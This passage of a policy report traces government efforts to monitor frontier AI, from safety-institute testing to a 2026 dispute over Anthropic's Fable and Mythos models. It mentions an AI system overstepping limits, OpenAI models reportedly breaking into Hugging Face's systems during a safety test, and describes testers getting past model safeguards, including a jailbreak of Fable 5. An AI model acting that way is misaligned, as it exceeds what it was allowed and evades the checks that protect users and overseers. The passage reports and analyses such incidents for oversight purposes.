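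Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, or 91.6 per cent, and universities produced one on their own. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which picks models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so it is not a complete count. The earlier figure of 96 per cent covers the ten largest models of each year, so the lower figure here doesn't mean that industry's share has fallen.

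Privately owned AI firms can also receive public money. Quartz reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion and China's was $12.4 billion, but that Chinese government funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000.

American officials noticed that a few companies were pulling ahead. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* recounts that in 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that consolidation threatened the country's competitiveness. But a government could solve the problem of too few competitors without learning anything more about what those companies were building.

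### Spending compared with the Manhattan Project

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan a combined $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending (buildings and equipment) in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) gives the same 2026 figures as Fitzgerald for Amazon, about $220 billion, and Microsoft, about $170 billion.

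The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Prices have risen by roughly half since 2008, so the project would cost about $33 billion in 2026. The four companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day, enough to pay for the project every two to three weeks.

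The American economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so shares of national output make a fairer comparison. In its most expensive year the project took 0.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Berg and Ho (2025) calculated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the same share would now be about $122 billion a year. Each of the four companies plans to spend more than that in 2026.

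VNBIS's *U.S. Economy in Q3 2025* (2026) reports that American GDP had passed $31 trillion a year by the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was growing at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent before adjusting for inflation, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If GDP for 2026 is between $31 trillion and $33 trillion, the companies' planned spending would be 2.2 to 2.4 per cent of it, or five to six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

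These figures overstate the companies' AI spending in some ways. Capital budgets also cover warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the new data centres are outside the United States, so American GDP is not quite the right comparison. But capital spending leaves out most salaries and the budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding those two firms' bills would count some of the money twice, because they rent much of their computing power from the same large companies.

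The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on industrial plants, but the Army was their only customer, whereas the AI companies expect to sell the output of their data centres to the public. A government that wanted to own the leading models today would have to take over large and growing businesses.

Overseeing advanced AI models can cost far less than building them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's yearly budget is a small fraction of what the reactors it regulates cost to build. The gap between government and private spending explains why governments no longer build the most advanced models, but not why governments know so little about them.

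### A proposal for governments to measure AI themselves

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark attributed governments' ignorance of AI development largely to a lack of effort. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge and Clark had just helped found Anthropic, so the call for more government scrutiny came partly from inside the industry.

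Governments mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and haphazard. They wanted permanent staff who would test products already on the market and watch research for signs of what was coming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already shown that a government agency could do such testing. In 2019 it examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark proposed testing systems continuously, because companies keep updating them.

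Officials could get early warning by following published papers and test scores, and by estimating how much computing power each developer was using. Whittlestone and Clark noted that with language models, more computing power directly increased the potential for both benefit and harm. Officials who knew where the largest computing clusters were would have some idea of who was about to release a powerful system.

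They wanted governments to keep the core of this work in-house, partly so that the public service would gain people who understood the technology. Universities and companies could do some of it under contract. They also recognized that such an office might fail by producing information that no policymaker used, and suggested starting with small projects that a particular department had requested, such as a national record of cases in which AI had caused harm.

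Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would release products that surprised officials, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also expected industry to step in and pay for measurement schemes that suited its own interests.

The proposal had a serious limitation, stated in a footnote. Governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see and would not ask for privileged access to company information. This made the idea cheap and easy for companies to accept, but it excluded unreleased models and depended on companies continuing to publish their research. Developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used to train many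 of them.

More recent proposals would require much more. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should make developers report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and should protect employees who expose problems. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

### What governments could see in November 2022

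OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and officials could try it like anyone else. OpenAI had finished training the underlying model early that year and had been selling developers access to closely related models for months. An office of the kind Whittlestone and Clark described could therefore have tested most of ChatGPT's abilities before its release. It probably would not have predicted the chatbot's popularity, which also surprised OpenAI.

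Officials could learn about the model only from the product itself, published papers and whatever OpenAI chose to tell them. The company did not need a licence, and no American law required it to show anyone the model's weights, its training data or the results of internal tests. NIST employed people who knew how to measure AI systems, but no government had set up an institute to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. Public researchers were also short of computing power. In 2020 Congress had ordered a plan for a national AI computing service, which a task force was still writing.

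The American government had more control over hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but no rule required American companies to disclose what they were training on the same chips.

In November 2022, OpenAI already had a much better model than ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 that August but did not announce it until March 2023. Government officials could not have learned anything about GPT-4 from the AI products on sale in November.

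## 2023 to 2025: testing institutes and calls for an AI Manhattan Project

After ChatGPT's release, the British and American governments began hiring people who could test AI models. These testers had access to some models before release, mostly because the companies allowed it. Other people thought testing was far too little and wanted the state to run the development of advanced AI, as it had run the development of the atomic bomb.

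### The British and American institutes

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release. No other government had such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The testers belonged to a task force modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. In November, when Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI).

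The companies had promised "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings and run it on government computers. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, partly because other governments, democratic or not, might then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. TIME adds that they thought staying on good terms with the companies was more important than continuing to ask for the weights.

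Testing on a company's own computers also risked letting its staff watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can plan advanced experiments on a harmless virus can probably plan them on a dangerous one. This works for general skills, but less well for facts that apply only to a particular weapon.

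UK AISI had £100 million of public money and recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues had doubted that good scientists would want to be inspectors, but the institute showed that a government could hire some. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

The American institute, US AISI, opened within NIST at about the same time, with roughly a tenth of the money. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had co-written the 2021 proposal for governments to measure AI, welcomed the agreements. The agreements gave officials more than that proposal had asked for, but the companies had signed voluntarily, and neither institute could stop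 a release.

### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave American officials a legal right to some of the companies' information. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand records from firms. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), a company developing a large enough model had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its own tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

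The order initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By Berg and Ho's figures, GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the order would not have covered it and was aimed at later models.

The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed making the reports quarterly. Each quarter a company would declare any large training run it had carried out or planned for the next six months, and would have 30 days to answer officials' follow-up questions. The department presented the reporting as a survey of whether American industry could support the country's defence, because the Act let it collect that kind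 of information.

Under the proposed rule, a company could still have kept a large new model from the public for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but it could not legally have hidden the model from the government. But officials would mostly have read the company's own test results, much as the NRC did before Three Mile Island.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Three days later he issued a second order (Federal Register, 2025) directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the first. The government lost this source of information about unreleased models because the new administration did not want the rule, even though the Defense Production Act still allowed a president to ask for the same information.

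### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They measured both models' skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also published tests of the safeguards meant to stop it from answering dangerous requests.

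For the hacking tests, the staff gave the model a set of software tools and a practice computer system containing a hidden piece of text called a flag. The model proposed a command, a program ran it and returned the result, and the model proposed another until it found the flag or reached the step limit. American testers used 40 challenges from public competitions. British testers used 47, including 32 they had developed privately to make the answers less likely to be in the models' training data.

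| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model compared with it | o1 | Best model compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improvement made to other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

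On the British scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The figures for Claude come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and most of those for o1 come from NIST's companion summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

On the whole, neither model was much more dangerous than those already on sale. The clearest exception was that o1 solved three code-breaking challenges that no other model had. In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most questions, but beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it specialist software. UK AISI did not publish its biology results. Both institutes routinely got past Claude's safeguards, and the US institute did so with publicly available methods.

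The differences between models were often smaller than they look. On the 40 public challenges, o1's score had a standard error of eight percentage points, so its ten-point lead could easily have come from the choice of challenges. The institutes also tested Claude again in December for comparison with o1. In October, its improvements to other AI models had averaged 57 per cent of the best human improvement, but in December no comparison model, including Claude, exceeded 49 per cent. Its score on the apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The model was the same both times, so the changes presumably came from how staff set up or ran the tests.

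Neither institute disclosed how many days it had, saying only that access lasted for "a limited period". Testing time was probably getting shorter across the industry. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was giving its safety testers days, and sometimes less than a week, after allowing six months for GPT-4. In July 2026 some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they were getting days instead of weeks.

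The short access period affected what the institutes could conclude. In their full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that they had tested an early version, which had trouble using software tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The British testers could not say how capable o1 might be at its best. Most of their hacking tasks were at novice or apprentice level, only two were at expert level, and none were at the level of a state's hackers. They had tried only one way of connecting the model to its tools.

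The institutes still had no access to the models' weights. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour were possible only inside the companies. In the report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The warning was accurate, since a regulator deciding on a licence would have needed much more evidence.

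The institutes gave the companies their findings before release, but did not disclose whether the companies changed anything in response. In September 2025, however, OpenAI reported that American government testers had found a way to take control of the computer used by its ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate websites, and that the company had fixed the flaws within one business day. Voluntary access worked well in that case because OpenAI had good reason to want the flaws fixed, but it would face a harder test if officials found a danger that took months to remove.

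### A new name and a narrower mission

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February.

CAISI kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden dangers in foreign models and to resist burdensome regulation of American companies by other governments. That autumn, CAISI published a test that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

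CAISI had a conflict of interest because it defended American companies abroad while testing their models at home. The AEC had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed reactors, but CAISI's was milder because it had no licences to grant. CAISI kept enough of its testers to be useful in 2026, when models with strong hacking ability alarmed the US government.

### Testing for nuclear secrets

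The companies could hire biologists and hackers to write test questions, but they could not do the same for nuclear weapons. Information about bomb design is Restricted Data, so Anthropic's staff could not lawfully look up the answers they needed to tell whether a model's advice about a weapon was correct.

Biden's order also told the Department of Energy to develop tools for judging whether AI models could produce nuclear threats. From April 2024, Anthropic let specialists from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, question Claude in a top-secret computing environment. The NNSA then gave the company a list of warning signs, written so that engineers without security clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and train a classifier, a program that sorts harmless questions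 about nuclear power or medicine from worrying ones about weapons.

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier was right about 96 per cent of the time in early tests and was already monitoring conversations with Claude. The figure comes from conversations written for testing, and someone trying to hide an interest in weapons might phrase things differently. Outsiders also cannot judge how much the classifier reduces the danger, because the NNSA's findings about Claude's nuclear knowledge are secret.

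Still, each side gained something it could not get alone. The government contributed knowledge it had accumulated since the Manhattan Project without having to build a frontier model. The arrangement would be hard to repeat in most other fields, since governments have no comparable monopoly on knowledge of viruses or software.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the focus on testing and regulation was misplaced. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, he predicted that the American government would take charge of advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. He compared leaving its development to private companies with developing atomic bombs by "letting Uber just improvise."

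He expected companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than any person, by about 2030. He thought it would make existing weapons obsolete, so a lead of a few months could decide a war. He argued that no company could protect its model weights against a determined effort by Chinese intelligence without strict vetting, guarded data centres and help from American agencies, and that no chief executive should command such powerful AI. He also thought the hardest safety decisions, such as whether to delay a training run while a rival caught up, would come too quickly for ordinary regulation and would need a military-style chain of command.

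Aschenbrenner imagined the companies merging "voluntarily" into a joint venture that worked for the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not expect the government to buy the companies outright. This arrangement would leave more in private hands than Groves's contracts did, because DuPont never owned Hanford. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to pay for the project openly and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials.

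His strongest argument is about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, goes further and asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. But state control would not guarantee secrecy, as Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project showed. The government could also help private companies with security without taking them over.

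The government might have a simpler legal route than nationalising the companies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the president could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to take control of the supply of computing power. No one outside the project could then train a frontier model, even though shareholders would still own the companies.

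By December 2026 no such project existed. Aschenbrenner thought one of the shocks that would set it off was an AI system hacking on its own, which had arguably happened. Axios reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. But the leading researchers still worked for private companies. Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so he could still be right, but he expected the US government to be moving towards a takeover by about then.

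### The commission's proposal and its possible size

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea its top recommendation. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted the government to give AI and data centre companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies, so the companies would have kept what they built. Congress had not created the programme by December 2026.

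Berg and Ho, of Epoch AI, calculated in July 2025 how much computing power a project like this could bring together. They assumed that the government would start it, pool the private sector's AI chips, and spend the same share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak. Apollo's share, 0.8 per cent, would be about $244 billion a year. They assumed that the money and political support would be available, and examined only what was physically possible.

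They assumed three years of spending at that rate, with 80 per cent going on hardware. They also assumed that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing power every year, and that the chips would run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. This gave a training run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations. A separate estimate, from Nvidia's expected chip sales, gave about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup>. They settled on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup>, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. They thought a run of that size would be possible by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than they would otherwise have expected.

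A run of that size would need the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought power would not be the main obstacle, because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government could give the project priority. They were less sure about the chips, because a war over Taiwan, where most of them are made, might persuade a government to start the project but would also cut off the supply. Engineers would also need time for smaller trial runs first.

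Their spending figure is already outdated, since the 2026 capital budgets of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft total about three times as much. A government project is therefore no longer needed to raise that much money. But Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the chips would give one project four to five times the computing power of the largest private one.

### Replies to the nationalisers

Some AI governance researchers instead expected the government to extend its control gradually, which they called soft nationalisation. The government might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then put permanent inspectors in the laboratories, as the NRC does at reactors. Later it might vet customers, approve training runs in advance or appoint company directors. Google and Microsoft are each worth more than a trillion dollars and use their AI models throughout their businesses. Buying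 them or splitting off their laboratories would be extremely expensive and would end up in court, so officials would have little reason to try if a cheaper measure achieved what they wanted.

This forecast has been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's so far, although Washington did not move steadily in one direction. It dropped Biden's reporting rule in 2025, then asserted its authority again in 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the public debate about nationalisation to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of the company's models.

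*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay published a month after Aschenbrenner's, accepts his predictions about the technology but not about the government. It argues that AI is a general input like electricity, steel and computers, which are essential to military power but come mostly from private firms. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly the whole production process. A country can protect its bombers by guarding the blueprints and the last few steps of production, without controlling every power station. On this view, an army would add its own secret data and software to a commercial model and would only have to guard those additions.

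Replying to the essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI has a bottleneck electricity lacks. Adding software to a model is easy, but a rival would struggle to get the chips and build the enormous cluster needed to train one. In this reader's view, that makes training more like uranium enrichment and stolen weights a serious loss. Another reader thought governments might notice the danger only after the knowledge and computing power had spread too widely to control.

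The disagreement depends largely on whether a commercial model is dangerous before an army adds anything to it, and the evidence from 2026 favours the objectors. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The model was dangerous without any secret military data. But this did not lead to a government takeover. Anthropic chose who could use the model and let the British institute test it.

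### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the nearest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but gives it a different purpose. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, where researchers can train specialised scientific models and use AI to plan and run experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years.

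The department owns the national laboratories, which contractors operate, along with their scientific instruments and decades of experimental data, some of it secret. Companies supply the chips, much of the cloud computing and the frontier models. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

The largest computer announced for the laboratories in 2025 was Solstice, which Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build at Argonne, near Chicago, with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Even if each Blackwell chip is as powerful as two or three H100s, Solstice would have about 1 per cent of the computing power in Berg and Ho's imagined project. It could train useful scientific models, but it would not put the government ahead of the companies.

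Groves's contractors left the government with the plants, the bomb and the patents, whereas the companies in the Genesis Mission keep their general-purpose models and can sell them to anyone. In January 2025 OpenAI had already agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. This would put the model's weights on a government machine, an arrangement British officials had sought without success in 2023. However, the purpose was to help the laboratory's scientists do research, not to let officials inspect the model.

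## 2026: Washington's response to models with strong hacking ability

At the start of 2026 no federal rule required AI companies to tell the government about their unreleased models. By mid-June the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models worldwide. Officials had learned about those models mainly from Anthropic, and about the flaw that alarmed them from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and competitor.

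### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The year's first confrontation was about how the armed forces could use AI. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that would let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out using them to control autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. The talks failed, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the company's models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved in the year's disputes. In March the Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American business. Defence contractors could no longer use the models in their work for the Pentagon.

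Groves never had this problem with DuPont, which had no say in how anyone used the bomb. Anthropic owned its models and could refuse. The Pentagon was entitled to find another supplier, but the designation went further by restricting what other companies could buy.

Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's main argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models made it a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

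The government's argument has some merit, because an army would not want a supplier to be able to change a weapon's behaviour remotely. But any company that keeps updating a model has the same ability, so the Pentagon probably singled out Anthropic because the company had publicly disagreed with officials.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too good at hacking to release to the public. The model had found "thousands" of major flaws in software, including web browsers and operating systems, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). It could also combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more after consulting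 US security agencies, so that they could repair their own software before criminals had similar tools.

Officials knew about Mythos before the public did because Anthropic told them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* lists the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other senior officials among those Anthropic briefed, and adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) got access to the model. The NSA got this access even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk.

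CISA helps protect banks, power plants and the government's civilian networks, but two weeks after the announcement it still could not use Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In June it was only about to get access. By then, according to Defense One (2026), technology officials across the government were complaining privately that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had not properly explained how to use the model to look for flaws.

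The Treasury moved faster. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to Treasury headquarters and told them to prepare for attacks by models like Mythos, as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes. Bessent then led much of the administration's response, mainly because an attack on the banks could damage the whole financial system.

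Some outsiders thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. That weakens one of the company's examples, although it is easier to detect a flaw that somebody has already found. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found no clear practical gain in the model's ability to find flaws. But it did find a real jump in the model's ability to exploit them, which is the more dangerous skill, so Anthropic's warning was sound on that point.

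The government had good information about Mythos in April, but only because Anthropic decided to provide it. The company chose whom to brief and when, and who could try the model first. A more secretive company could have told the government nothing.

### Executive Order 14409

Mythos changed minds in an administration that had spent a year removing rules on AI. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a news report that by early May officials were planning a working group on how to review new models, and that some were considering a process like Britain's. Officials drafted an executive order, and the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign it on 21 May.

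The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning without telling other officials. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks relayed an industry fear that a voluntary review would turn into compulsory licensing and let China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

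The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this short-sighted. They argued that if an AI system caused a serious attack before the government had a settled procedure, officials would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach. They conceded that the draft had drawbacks. Its review window was 90 days, and companies had recently released six models in three months, so the government's testers might not have kept up.

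Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a secret set of tests for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials then had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

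- A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing passes the threshold.
- If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The company and the government can choose those partners together.

The order expressly bars using these provisions to require a licence or any other permit for new models. It also puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs.

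The NSA was a sensible choice for judging hacking ability because it employs professional hackers. But the order doesn't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a company or foreign government that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them.

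Many news reports described the 30 days as a review before public release. An article in Just Security points out that the period comes before release to trusted partners, who may then have exclusive access to the model indefinitely. This gives the government an informal say over who can use the best models and for how long, if companies cooperate. Anthropic had already restricted Mythos in a similar way on its own initiative.

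### The June shutdown

On 9 June, one week after the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed questions about hacking or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. It had given them a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were due to receive Mythos Preview, and they had approved it. It later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access, but according to *Washington Post* reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. SK Telecom, which some reports identified as the company, said there was no basis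 for linking it to China.

Amazon provided the immediate cause. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also develops its own AI models. Its researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell Bessent, and he did that day. He also said he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

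At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

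Each side blamed the other. The accounts below come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios or Fox Business, though Anthropic also explained its view of the jailbreak publicly.

| Point in dispute | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the government had agreed to the release | Officials had made clear that Fable would be the first test of the June order, and Anthropic did not honour it | Anthropic gave notice several times and received explicit approval |
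| How Anthropic reacted to the warning | It brushed the problem off and would not pause the model | It never refused to fix anything, and officials gave it no details |
| Whether officials could reach its leaders | Staff said that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| How serious the jailbreak was | It opened up the full hacking ability of the more advanced model | It revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

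An official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic "came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork". The official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* thought the company's attitude had destroyed trust. Outsiders can't determine which side behaved rudely, but there is better evidence about the jailbreak.

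In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker ones, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders ask every day.

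Anthropic had the better case on the jailbreak itself. It had an obvious stake in these results and had itself shown Moussouris the report, but it named the models it had tested, so others could repeat the work. The government had given the company only verbal evidence and did not explain its concern in the letter.

Officials had a stronger reason to worry about Fable in general. Anthropic had said in April that this class of model was too dangerous to release. It now admitted that no company could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak for Fable eventually. It planned to use several layers of safeguards and monitor for misuse, which would make attacks difficult and quick to detect. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on those safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. People could reasonably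 disagree about whether that was enough, but a 90-minute deadline left no time to discuss it.

The government also had staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, who could have checked Amazon's claim. CAISI had been examining Anthropic's models since 2024. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party validated the claim before Lutnick sent his letter. The administration acted after about one day, on another company's report and when nobody had been hurt, whereas the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX and had two crashed airliners as evidence.

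Rasser calls it "the very definition of capture" when unchecked corporate claims determine what the government does. The episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, which requires intent, because nobody has shown that Jassy wanted the models withdrawn. He raised the subject in passing and said that other companies' models worried him too. Still, a less scrupulous competitor could easily exploit a government that cannot check what companies tell it. Rasser's proposal for a permanent review process would help reduce that risk.

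### How the models came back

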